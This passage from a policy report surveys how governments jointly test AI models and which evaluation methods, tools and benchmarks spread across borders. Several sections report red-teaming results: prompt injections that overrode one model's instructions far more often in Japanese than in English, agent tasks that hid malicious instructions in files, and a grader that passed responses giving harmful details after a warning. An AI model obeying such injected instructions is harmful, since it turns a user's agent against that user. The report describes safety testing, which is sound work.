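| SQuAD2.0 (F1 score) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

On GSM8K, all three institutes showed the model eight solved examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the United States used the same eight. To find out why Singapore's score was so low, the institutes shared their code and read one another's records of the model's responses. They had set different limits on response length, and their programs extracted the final answer differently. A model gets no credit if its response is cut off before it reaches the right answer, or if it writes the answer in a form the program doesn't recognise.

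On SQuAD2.0, the teams' scores differed because they prompted the model differently, not because anyone had made a mistake. The American team wrote detailed instructions and had the model reason step by step, while the other two teams gave it basic instructions and let it answer directly. The American score is therefore closer to what a determined user can get out of the model.

The American and British teams' scores on SQuAD2.0 were 9.4 points apart, even though the teams reported error margins of only 0.3 and 0.4 points. A ministry that saw only the American result would have thought it knew the model's ability to within a fraction of a point.

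A government that wants to use another's score therefore also needs the settings, and preferably the code and the model's responses. The three institutes in effect used Llama the way metrology institutes use a reference weight, and they found a fault at one laboratory that it might not have noticed alone. But this took weekly meetings between experts, even though the questions were easy and public. Comparing results on a secret test would be harder, because the records needed to explain a strange score also contain the questions.

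The American team also ran the model on a test in fourteen languages. It did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The team had given it worked examples only in English, which may have widened the gap.

### Testing in ten languages

Singapore, Japan and the UK led the next exercise and published a summary in February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English, French, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Cantonese, Malay, Farsi, Swahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. A third model graded each response as acceptable or unacceptable, and then a speaker of the language graded it too.

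Across languages, the human graders accepted an average of 85.1 per cent of one model's responses and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Most languages did slightly worse than English, and none was more than about 15 points behind. The differences were much larger for some kinds of attack. Japan's institute found that prompt injections, which try to override a model's instructions, worked on one model 63.7 per cent of the time in Japanese and 26.3 per cent in English. On privacy, though, English did worse than several other languages.

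#### What the automated grader missed

The automated grader's judgements differed from people's on 18.9 per cent of responses in Japanese and 15 per cent in Telugu, but on no more than 5 per cent in four of the ten languages. Japan's institute also published a breakdown for 800 responses to one set of prompts. People found 111 of them (13.9 per cent) unacceptable. The grader rejected 52 of these and accepted the other 59. It rejected no response that a person had accepted, so it rated only 6.5 per cent of the 800 as unacceptable. Its most common error was accepting responses that began with a warning and then gave the harmful details anyway.

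The human grades also have weaknesses. Many languages had only one or two graders. Graders could see the automated grader's verdict, which may have influenced them, so the true disagreement between human and automated grades could be larger. In the next exercise, the institutes kept the automated verdicts on a separate sheet.

#### What changed in translation

Some prompts turned into different tests when translated. An English prompt asked a model to "forge" someone's handwriting, but the Malay version used a word that just means "copy". Another prompt tried to get a model to infringe the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Canada's grader, who judged the Cantonese responses by Canadian law, pointed out that the copyright had expired there in 2016.

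In Telugu, many responses counted as harmless because they had nothing to do with the question. One model answered more than 75 per cent of the Telugu prompts in English. A high safety score in Telugu can therefore mean that the model barely understands the language, and the score may get worse as the model improves. India would need Telugu speakers to interpret such a score.

The institutes also tested Mistral Large on cyber tasks, some of which Japan and South Korea had translated. This time they agreed on the prompts beforehand. Doing so saved time and made the responses easier to compare, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

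### Testing agents

The members published their third exercise, which covered agents in two parts, in July 2025, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025). *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the details.

#### Fraud and leaks

Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models each attempted 156 tasks in nine languages, using simulated tools such as email. Some tasks were openly criminal, like finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests. Some of these hid a malicious instruction in a file the agent had to read, and others contained a trap, such as a password in one of the tweets the agent was asked to post. Most tasks came from public benchmarks, but Kenya's institute wrote ten new fraud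 tasks.

The larger, closed model passed 46 per cent of its tasks on average, and the smaller, open-weight model passed 23 per cent. These figures overstate how dangerous the agents were, because an agent could also fail a harmless task by refusing it or by not managing to use the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks. A buyer would want separate scores for safety and competence, since a better model may become more dangerous by being more competent.

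The institutes used two automated graders. One disagreed with people in about 23 per cent of cases and the other in about 28 per cent. The graders were more lenient than people for most languages, but both were stricter for Mandarin. A government that used them to compare results across languages would partly be measuring how strict the graders were in each.

People also found some tasks hard to grade. For instance, they sometimes disagreed on whether an agent may send patient data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. The institutes ran each test only once, and a difference of 2 percentage points amounts to only about three tasks. Seah and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are too rough for close comparisons between languages.

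#### Cyberattacks

UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two other models, E and F, on two sets of hacking puzzles, Cybench and InterCode. They changed one setting at a time to see which affected the results. The choice of benchmark mattered most, while rewording the agents' instructions or taking away one of their tools made no significant difference.

Temperature, which controls how random a model's responses are, did affect the results. Model E did worse at high temperatures, while Model F hardly changed. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the official summary, reverses the two models' results. The error is harmless here because the models are anonymous, but it is a reason to read the full report before relying on a summary.

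Doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. But in UK AISI's later tests on a simulated company network, newer models were still improving when the limit reached 100 million. Rather than a fixed number, the summary sensibly recommends finding the point where extra tokens stop helping a comparable model and setting the limit above it.

The pilot had shown that small differences in settings can matter a lot, but here most didn't. An institute can't tell in advance which will matter for a new model, so it has to record them all and try out a few. It also has to check that the tasks work. Both agents ran into faults in their virtual computers on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed. They could still have solved these tasks another way, but the faults may have lowered their scores.

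#### The American absence

The United States is not listed as a participant in the agent exercise, and UK AISI's summary of that exercise does not explain why. It is also missing from the list in the full report on the ten-language exercise, although the February 2025 summary credits it with input and analysis on the cyber tasks.

No Americans took part in the agent exercise, but the testers ran Cybench, an American test, with code that CAISI had written and made public. This gives some support to the view that governments gain influence by giving their tests away.

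### Joint American and British tests

CAISI and UK AISI have worked together more closely than the other members. Before Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, specialists from both institutes had access to it for a limited period and gave Anthropic their findings, according to the introduction to their report, which Longterm Wiki reproduces. They did the same with OpenAI's o1 that December.

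Jointly testing an unreleased model takes more trust than jointly testing Llama, which anyone can download. Anthropic and OpenAI each had to give two governments access to an unreleased model, and each government had to trust the other to keep it secure. The institutes could then compare findings while the developer still had time to act on them. Other members of the Network had only the published reports.

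Hersey (2024), in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, wondered whether doubts about the American institute's future would end such cooperation. Both institutes later tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards, and in July 2026 they jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3. The partnership has survived a change of government in Washington and the American institute's renaming as CAISI in 2025. But the two countries have shared intelligence for decades, so their partnership is little evidence of whether CAISI could work the same way with Kenya or France.

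Joint testing also differs from mutual recognition, because when both institutes test a model, neither has to accept the other's result in place of its own.

### The San Diego principles

In December 2025 CAISI hosted the other members in San Diego, alongside a large machine-learning conference. The principles they agreed on appeared the following February. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight:

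- Decide what an evaluation is for before designing it.
- Explain the methods well enough for others to repeat the work.
- Match the effort put into elicitation to the purpose, whether that is to find a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use.
- Check the quality of the work, for example by reading transcripts.
- Describe each evaluation separately in the report.
- Write the main findings so that non-specialists can understand them.
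- Give the uncertainty, and make test conditions realistic.
- Consider different languages and cultures.

Members had learned several of these from problems they ran into in the joint tests. The agreed points were easy to sign because most are hard to disagree with and none sets a minimum, such as how many transcripts to read.

The most demanding principle is that others should be able to repeat the work. CAISI's private tests can't fully meet it, and the US government's classified cyber benchmarking falls far short. Members left themselves some room by listing what evaluators should share as an open question. They also left open what to prioritise on a small budget, how to test whole systems rather than models alone, how flexible report templates should be, and whether each evaluation needs a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm.

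UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises answers that three members have since proposed. Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible, with exceptions for dangerous material such as chemical-weapons questions and working jailbreaks. France's institute wants evaluators to ask first which decision depends on the result, then start with tests that need few resources and go further only if these reveal something. Singapore's institute describes how to build realistic tests for a complete system. The Network hasn't adopted any of these as common policy.

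The two governments that announced the principles presented them differently. UK AISI credited the members jointly. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) said the consensus "reflects many of CAISI's ongoing efforts", including its draft on benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2. It added that CAISI takes part to promote practices that reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence".

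It isn't clear who influenced whom. CAISI published its draft in January 2026, after the San Diego meeting and before the principles came out, so the draft may reflect the discussions as well as have shaped them. Some of the ideas are older than both, since the pilot had already led members to discuss fixing and recording their methods before a test.

### The July 2026 guide

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guide to good practice, *Best Practice*, around its July 2026 meeting in Seoul. The guide is meant for outside evaluators who run existing tests that a program or a language model can grade.

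#### What it takes from NIST

The guide takes its three design principles and its order of steps, from defining an objective to running the test, from NIST's draft. At nearly every step it refers readers to NIST AI 800-2 for more detail, so anyone who follows the guide closely will also use the American document.

#### What it adds

The main addition is advice on elicitation, much of it from UK AISI. Evaluators often try many prompts before they settle on one. If they pick the prompt that does best on the same questions they use for the final score, the score will be too high, for the same reason that a company gains by submitting only the best of many versions to a leaderboard. The guide therefore tells evaluators to divide the questions into three sets:

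- two to five questions for first experiments
- 70 to 80 per cent for choosing prompts and settings
- 20 to 30 per cent for the final score

This removes the bias but makes the score less precise. With 200 questions, a model that gets 60 per cent right has a margin of error of about 6.8 points. If the evaluator keeps only 20 per cent of them for the final score, that leaves 40 questions, and the margin is

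1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 40) ≈ 0.15,

or 15 points. Two models would have to be very far apart before such a test could separate them. The guide does say that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the number of questions matters more. An evaluator with a small benchmark would do better to choose the prompts on a different set of questions altogether.

For other advice, the guide refers to work from elsewhere in the Network: a Singaporean starter kit on checking automated graders and a joint paper by UK AISI and CAISI on reading transcripts. It also mentions that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. Because companies can use that code to show that they comply with the AI Act, it has more legal weight than the guide or NIST's draft.

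#### What it leaves out

NIST's draft has a stage on analysing and reporting results. The Network kept some of this, such as error margins and good records, but put the interpretation of results outside the guide's scope, even though common ways of interpreting tests were one of the Network's founding priorities. Two governments could follow the guide exactly, get the same score and still disagree on whether the model is dangerous.

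The guide doesn't cover how to write new tests, so it is of limited use to a country that wants questions in its own languages. It also has no section on translation or multilingual testing, although members spent much of two exercises on the subject and made it one of the San Diego principles. It mostly leaves agents to other documents, including NIST's draft, but members plan to work on agents next.

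Even the vocabulary isn't settled. The guide uses "evaluation" for a set of tasks, which many others call a benchmark, and "testing run" for the whole activity.

#### How American is the shared method?

Ten members have endorsed a guide that follows an American outline. This is the best evidence so far that governments are coming to share an American method of testing AI. NIST achieved this with a draft it had published only six months earlier, whereas an ISO standard takes much longer.

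The United States belongs to the Network and helped with the preparatory work for the guide, so other countries did not choose the American method independently. Many of the guide's specific instructions come from the British. Members also gave up very little by agreeing to the guide, because it isn't binding and an institute can ignore any part that doesn't suit it. If NIST changes its draft, the Network will have to decide whether to change the guide.

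There would be stronger evidence of the guide's influence if an evaluator in a country outside the Network used it without being asked, or if a government required it in its contracts. For now, CAISI's influence is easier to see in the agent exercise, where British, European and Australian testers used its Cybench code because they needed a working version of the test.

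## Which tests, tools and standards are used across borders today?

An AI company launching a model, whether Google or Alibaba, will probably cite American benchmarks. American universities and companies wrote most of these tests, and the US government wrote almost none. Among government products, Britain's Inspect software has the clearest record of use abroad. Singapore is trying to turn its testing methods into an international standard. The EU can fine a foreign company that sells a powerful model in Europe without evaluating it.

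Partnerships, memberships and memoranda are weak evidence of adoption, because they take governments little effort to announce and may change nothing. The evidence is stronger when somebody abroad runs a test, builds on a tool or makes a decision because of a result.

### Methods

#### NIST's AI Risk Management Framework

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 as a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. It has four parts. "Govern" covers who is responsible for risks, "map" covers what could go wrong in a particular setting, "measure" covers testing and monitoring, and "manage" covers what to do about the results. NIST added a companion document on generative AI in 2024.

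The framework's measurement section tells organisations to choose suitable metrics and document them. It doesn't name a benchmark or set a passing score, so a bank in Osaka could follow the whole framework without running an American test.

The main evidence of foreign interest in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is a set of "crosswalks", tables that match the items in one framework with those in another. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists five for Asian frameworks: two for Singapore, two for Japan and one for South Korea. In the Korean one, the country's Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA, 2024) listed the relevant parts of the American framework for each of the 67 items in its guidebook on trustworthy AI. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk*, the first Singaporean one, from 2023, shows companies how adopting one country's framework can help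 them meet the other's criteria. *Crosswalk Between NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), does the same for NIST's document on generative AI.

The effort three countries put into crosswalks suggests that the framework is being used. But a crosswalk also lets each country keep its own framework. A Singaporean company can stay with AI Verify and look up the American equivalent when a customer asks for it. NIST warns that listing a crosswalk doesn't mean it endorses the other framework, or that either framework fully covers the other.

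Japan has gone a little further. Japan AISI (2025) lists a July 2024 Japanese translation of the American framework among the institute's early work, and the institute also translated the accompanying playbook. A translation is more useful than a crosswalk to someone who wants to follow the American text itself, but it doesn't show how many Japanese companies follow that text.

NIST's list has no crosswalk for an African or Latin American country's framework. Its only entry for Europe is a comparison NIST made in January 2023, when the EU's AI Act was still a proposal. ITU's 2025 report *AI Standards for Global Impact* says crosswalks in general are also limited, because the vocabularies of NIST, ISO and other bodies only partly overlap and translating between them is slow and error-prone. Test results therefore remain hard to compare across borders.

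Deshmukh calls American standards and evaluation practices the default template for other countries, and cites the close fit between NIST's framework and international standards as evidence. But that fit could equally mean that NIST follows the international standards bodies. NIST has said both that it wants international standards to incorporate its framework and that aligning the framework with existing ISO and IEC standards is a priority.

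#### The ISO/IEC testing standards

ISO and IEC write their AI standards in a joint committee called SC 42. China takes part along with the United States, Britain, Japan and several EU countries, so the committee can give a method a kind of approval that the Network can't.

The committee's series on AI testing is numbered 42119. One part, published in November 2025, is 34 pages long and costs 159 Swiss francs (ISO, 2025). This part explains how to apply an existing series on software testing to AI. The tester identifies a system's risks and uses them to decide which kinds of test to run. The document is an overview and doesn't supply test questions.

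SGS's *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026) lists drafts of more specific parts on verification, red-teaming and generative AI. SGS, a testing company, stands to gain business from such standards, but its list is a fair guide to what the committee is writing.

Singapore proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, the part on generative AI, which is meant to standardise benchmarking and red-teaming so that different testers can reproduce and compare results, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). Singapore hosted the committee's meeting in April 2026, with more than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts. The proposal builds on Singapore's testing toolkit, its starter kit for testing applications and its Global AI Assurance Sandbox, according to VietnamPlus' *Singapore pioneers standardisation of generative AI testing*. American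 think tanks want the United States to do the same and bring a draft based on practical experience before anyone else has one.

The document Singapore announced is not yet an international standard, though Enterprise Singapore calls it the first of its kind. Techgoondu's *Singapore proposes global standard to test generative AI systems to build trust* (2026) noted in April that it had not yet been confirmed. ISO lists it as an approved project for which a working group has prepared a draft. It is due to become a technical specification, which ISO uses when a subject is still developing or members can't yet agree on a full standard.

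The draft is also narrow in scope, covering only systems that take text and return text. This leaves out image generators and many of the agents that governments now worry about. A ministry could use it to test a chatbot that answers questions about benefits, but would need something else for an agent that processes benefit claims.

#### European law

Unlike NIST and ISO, the EU can punish companies that ignore its rules. Its AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is headquartered.

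The strictest testing duties are for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can also use benchmark results to decide. Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and to document attempts to make them misbehave. The Commission can also run its own evaluations. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

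But the Act doesn't specify which protocols and tools to use. For high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks with the help of measurement and benchmarking bodies. The law therefore created demand for testing methods before they were available.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills part of the gap. It is a voluntary guide to complying with the Act (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*). Its safety chapter asks for valid and reproducible evaluations, a serious effort to elicit a model's capabilities and, in many cases, outside evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and France's Mistral signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and convince the Commission that its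 own approach is good enough.

A voluntary method could become more or less compulsory for an American developer as follows:

1. The Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write a standard for evaluating general-purpose models.
2. The bodies agree on a text, and the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's official journal.
3. Regulators then presume that a developer who follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers.
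4. A developer who prefers another method may use it, but has to prove that it is as good and risks a fine if the Commission disagrees.
5. The developer's lawyers recommend the official method, and its engineers use the same tests for the version they sell elsewhere.

The method could come from outside Europe. CEN and CENELEC often adopt ISO and IEC texts, so a method that began in a NIST draft could pass through SC 42 and reach American companies as a European legal requirement. But the text would need changes to fit the AI Act, which is about risks to people's health, safety and rights, while ISO's risk management standards treat risk mainly as something that affects an organisation's objectives.

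Europe has made little progress on common standards for testing AI. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have concentrated on high-risk systems rather than frontier models, and they missed their original deadline of April 2025. For frontier models, the closest thing to an official method is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which leaves the choice of tests largely to the developers.

Private groups have begun to write tests based on the Act. Deshmukh mentions COMPL-AI, which turns broad legal obligations into technical tests. ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the Swiss company LatticeFlow released it in 2024. It has no official status and relies heavily on well-known American benchmarks, including MMLU for general knowledge and HumanEval for programming. A company that used it to prepare for European law would therefore mostly be running American tests.

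### Tests and tools

#### Inspect

UK AISI released Inspect as free software in May 2024. To write a test in it, an evaluator supplies a set of questions or tasks, a procedure for getting the model to attempt them (perhaps with tools such as a web browser), and a rule for scoring the result. Inspect runs the test on any model and keeps a detailed log of what the model did. A companion collection has more than 200 ready-made evaluations.

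UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, from June 2026, names two outside users of Inspect. Apollo Research, a British evaluator, tried Inspect for three months, then dropped its own software because Inspect had features that "would take us months to build ourselves". METR, in California, has built its testing platform on Inspect and contributes code to it. More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect's main program. UK AISI says other governments also use Inspect but doesn't name them.

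The United States is among the countries that use Inspect. Although CAISI could have written its own agent for the agent tests in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, it used one that comes with Inspect and alternates between reasoning about what to do and doing it.

This is strong evidence, because replacing a testing system takes effort and Apollo, METR and CAISI all had the skill to build their own. UK AISI calls Inspect and its related programs the most widely used government-backed evaluation tools in the world. That may well be true, but UK AISI hasn't published a user count that would allow a comparison with Singapore's tools.

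Outsiders wrote most of the ready-made evaluations, so Britain has more influence over how people test than over what they measure. This influence comes through features such as the program's built-in agent and log format. The new playbook extends it to the infrastructure around a test, such as safe places to run untrusted code and systems for tracking what each test costs. A country starting a new institute could copy nearly all of it.

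One British test has also appeared in an American government report. UK AISI and CAISI used UK AISI's simulated company network in their joint assessment of Kimi K3. The full attack on the network has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network has no defenders and doesn't penalise an attacker for setting off alarms, so these scores don't show how a model would do against a well-protected company.

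#### AI Verify and Moonshot

Singapore launched AI Verify in 2022, before the current wave of chatbots. It combines a questionnaire about a company's procedures with technical tests of whether a system is fair, whether it is robust and whether users can find out why it made a decision. The technical tests suit older kinds of AI, such as programs that decide who gets a loan.

Project Moonshot, which tests language models, followed in 2024. A user connects a model, chooses from a menu of benchmarks and gets a report. Moonshot also helps users try attacks on the model by hand. It is easier to use than Inspect for a company without specialist programmers, but Inspect is better suited to complicated tests of agents.

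Google, Microsoft and IBM joined the AI Verify Foundation as leading members, and the Network's guide recommends Moonshot, but neither fact shows how many foreign companies run the software. The crosswalks with NIST and the proposal to ISO are better signs of influence, but they concern Singapore's methods rather than its software. There is no evidence of Moonshot's adoption as specific as Apollo's decision to replace its own system with Inspect.

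#### AILuminate

MLCommons, an American non-profit whose members include many of the big technology companies, released the AILuminate safety benchmark in December 2024. It tests whether a chatbot gives unsafe responses to prompts in 12 categories, such as violent crime, suicide and hate. Developers can practice on about 12,000 prompts, and MLCommons keeps about 12,000 others hidden from them. Other AI models grade the responses.

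MLCommons bases the final grade mostly on how a system compares with reference models. A system gets the middle grade, "good", if its rate of unsafe responses is between half and one and a half times theirs. If the reference models respond unsafely to 2 per cent of the prompts, a "good" system does so for 1 to 3 per cent. Buyers may find a grade easier to use than a percentage, but if MLCommons chose safer reference models, a chatbot could get a worse grade without having changed.

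AILuminate began in English, and MLCommons later added French and worked with Singapore's AI Verify Foundation on a Chinese version. An American test could plausibly spread this way, because a foreign partner helps write it and MLCommons keeps the questions secret, as NIST does for face recognition. However, none of the 15 tests that developers highlighted most often in their 2025 launch announcements is a safety benchmark.

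#### China's standards and tests

China is the only country besides the United States with a large number of leading AI developers, and it has its own testing rules. Özcan and colleagues report that its 2023 measures on generative AI cover both open and closed models but deal mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights rather than with the unexpected abilities of advanced models.

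China's national standard GB/T 45654, in force since November 2025, lists 31 risks, including content that incites people to overthrow the state, discrimination, and violations of privacy. A company has to build a bank of at least 2,000 questions about these risks, draw at least 1,000 at random, and show that at least 90 per cent of its service's responses are acceptable. The service also has to refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions that it shouldn't answer, and no more than 5 per cent of a set that it should.

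This standard is more precise than anything in NIST's framework or the EU's code because it sets a passing score. But each company writes its own questions, so two companies that both score 93 per cent haven't taken the same test. The standard is formally voluntary, but a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public has to register it with the authorities, who expect it to meet these requirements.

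The standard's definition of acceptable content makes it hard for other countries to adopt. A government in Kenya has no reason to test whether a model respects the Chinese Communist Party's political red lines. Other countries could more easily adopt the parts on privacy and discrimination, and the idea of testing whether a model refuses too often.

China also has official test suites. For example, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, runs a safety benchmark with an industry alliance. No foreign government appears to require results from any Chinese suite.

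Chinese institutions are looking for partners. In a July 2025 action plan, the Chinese government proposed a world AI cooperation organisation and called for more standards through ISO, IEC and ITU. A more recent attempt is the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2026. Zeng Yi of Renmin University in Beijing and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work. Contributors include people from Smart Africa, the Arab ICT Organization, Sri Lanka's cybersecurity response team and the British Standards Institution.

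The World Internet Conference assessed how ready 24 countries were to deal with the risks of advanced AI, and found most of them better prepared in their institutions than in technical evaluation. It wants countries to coordinate their evaluations so that the evidence is comparable, and to make testing tools and methods available to more of them. This would appeal to governments that can't afford an institute of their own and don't belong to the Network.

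So far it is an offer, and the contributors haven't committed their organisations to anything. The writers themselves used Western measurements too. The sources for their chart of AI progress include Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis, a company whose index is widely used in the West.

#### The benchmarks that companies cite

The best evidence on private benchmarks comes from *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026). It covers every benchmark that 11 developers highlighted in their announcements of 139 models released in 2025. Seven of the developers are American or European and four are Chinese. The table ranks six of the seven most popular benchmarks by how many developers and models used them.

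| Benchmark | Subject | Origin | Rank among Western developers | Rank among Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Mathematics | US school competition | 3 | 3 |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | US researchers | 1 | 8 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | US universities | 6 | 1 |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | Canadian university | 7 | 2 |
| MMMU | Questions with images | US and Canadian universities, with others | 2 | 30 |
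| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | Princeton and OpenAI | 5 | 5 |

Chinese developers have their own national tests, but they prefer North American ones when presenting their models to an international audience. They chose these voluntarily because they want foreign customers to compare their models with GPT and Claude, which is an example of the network effect.

Only 0.4 per cent of the benchmarks' authors worked for a government, compared with 44 per cent in industry and 39 per cent in universities. CAISI can hardly give government a larger role through secret tests, because developers can't run those tests themselves and report the scores in their announcements. It would have to publish some of its tests or let companies quote the results.

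CAISI itself depends on outsiders for benchmarks. It built only two of the nine in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, and based one of those on hacking puzzles from Arizona State University. FrontierScience, another of the nine, came from OpenAI, whose models CAISI was comparing with DeepSeek's. V4 Pro did about as well on FrontierScience as most of the American models, so there is no sign that the benchmark favoured OpenAI, but a Chinese critic would notice who made it.

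##### Where the 63.2 per cent comes from

The figure that Deshmukh cited as a sign of fragmentation comes from Baack and colleagues. They found 231 different benchmarks, of which 146 appeared in the announcements of a single developer:

146 / 231 ≈ 63.2 per cent.

The figure counts every benchmark once, no matter how many developers cite it, so it can make the field look more divided than it is. Suppose ten developers cite the same five tests, and each adds one test of its own. There are then 15 tests, and 10 of them, or 67 per cent, are cited by only one developer. Yet five of the six scores in each developer's announcement can be compared with every other developer's.

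Real developers' choices overlap less than this. The most frequently highlighted benchmark, AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8 per cent of announcements, the tenth in 24.5 per cent and the fifteenth in 16 per cent. If developers chose independently, two random announcements would both include AIME 2025 about 22 per cent of the time (0.468²). A buyer will therefore often find that two companies haven't published scores on the same test, although a few tests are common enough to serve as a partial default.

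Baack and colleagues looked only at launch announcements, so the figure doesn't cover the longer technical documents where developers report most of their safety tests. It also depends on how many developers the sample includes. Among the Western developers alone, the share was 70.3 per cent, probably because fewer companies could have shared a test.

Other researchers treat developers' choices as a sign of which tests matter. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) checked benchmarks for errors if at least two release reports had cited them. This rule is reasonable, but it may let in a benchmark that only one developer uses, if that developer cites it in two reports. In Baack and colleagues' data, 142 benchmarks appeared in more than one release, but only 85 of those appeared in releases from more than one developer.

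A benchmark's popularity is a poor guide to its quality. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29 per cent of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, had answers that published research contradicted. More than 60 per cent of the year's mentions of the benchmark came after that report. Developers also disagree about what a test measures. The LiveCodeBench paper presents the benchmark as a test of programming, but only 53.7 per cent of the announcements that cited it described it that way. Others called it a test of reasoning, and one xAI announcement labelled it "Cost-efficient Intelligence". A government can't assume that companies will adopt its test just because it is more accurate.

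##### A default that moves

Even the popular tests don't stay popular for long. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) compares published scores and finds that Indian models do best on MMLU and MATH-500, tests of general knowledge and mathematics. The developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 no longer report scores on either test and use harder ones instead. An Indian ministry that wants to compare a domestic model with GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 on MMLU or MATH-500 would have to run the tests itself.

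Companies may stop reporting a test because it is saturated, as with MMLU, on which several models now score above 90 per cent. They may also leave out a score because the test is expensive or the result is unflattering, and outsiders usually can't tell which reason applies. The leading developers in effect decide when the default test changes, and everyone else has to catch up. A government could offer more continuity by running older and newer tests on the same models and publishing both sets of results.

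### Results

Evaluation results are used across borders less than tests, tools and standards are. Some governments exchange results, and companies mention them, but there seems to be no public case of a government basing a decision about an AI model on another government's evaluation.

In early 2025, Italy blocked DeepSeek's chatbot, South Korea suspended new downloads of it, and Taiwan and Australia banned it from government devices. These governments acted on concerns about privacy and security, without waiting for a benchmark. CAISI didn't publish its first evaluation of DeepSeek until that September, so its findings can't have caused the bans, though they may have confirmed what officials already believed.

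Britain is in the best position to supply results that others would use. It has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft to test models before release. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, an article from the Washington think tank CEPA, describes its institute, UK AISI, as ahead of the others. The title overstates the case, because access to models lets UK AISI learn about them but doesn't make it a standard-setter unless others act on its findings.

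UK AISI says it signed an agreement with Australia's institute in May 2026 to work on good practice in evaluation and share research findings. A month later it published a joint statement with Germany on advanced AI. Australian officials who receive a British report can choose to rely on it instead of repeating the work, but the agreement doesn't appear to oblige them to accept the report's conclusions.

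#### What companies report

Developers publish a system card with most major models, describing the model's abilities and risks and how they were tested. Some cards mention testing by foreign governments. OpenAI reported in its August 2025 card for GPT-5 that CAISI and UK AISI had both tested the model's cyber, biological and chemical abilities and its safeguards. Anthropic's September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 includes a section on UK AISI's tests for misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that go against the developer's intentions.

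The two American companies thus use a British government office to support claims about their own products. Neither had to invite the British, so this is a form of cross-border trust, but a limited one. Each company decides what goes into its card, and readers often learn more about who did the testing than what the testers found. Two cards from 2025 also don't show what the whole industry does, or whether the practice has grown since.

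Before relying on an evaluation, a foreign regulator would need to see the evaluator's own report. For American models, CAISI has published little that a regulator could adopt.

### How far has each candidate spread?

The ratings in the last column are rough judgements, based on what people abroad have done with each candidate.

| Candidate | Made by | What it spreads | Evidence of use or influence abroad | Reach so far |
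|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST | Method | Crosswalks with three Asian countries, Japanese translation | Wide as a reference, unclear in practice |
| ISO/IEC 42119 series | SC 42, with Singapore proposing the part on generative AI | Method | One overview published, other parts in draft | Early |
| AI Act and Code of Practice | EU | Method | American developers signed the code | Strong legal force, but few specific tests |
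| Inspect | UK AISI | Software, and some habits of testing | METR and CAISI use it | Wide among specialists |
| AI Verify and Moonshot | Singapore | Software and method | Foreign members, crosswalks, basis for the ISO/IEC proposal | Moderate for methods, unclear for software |
| AILuminate | MLCommons | Test | Versions in other languages, Singaporean partner | Limited |
| GB/T 45654 and official suites | China | Method and passing scores | Foreign contributors to a wider call for shared tools | Mostly domestic |
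| GPQA Diamond, AIME and similar | Mostly US universities and companies | Test | Chinese developers cite them at launch | Widest of all, but each lasts only a few years |
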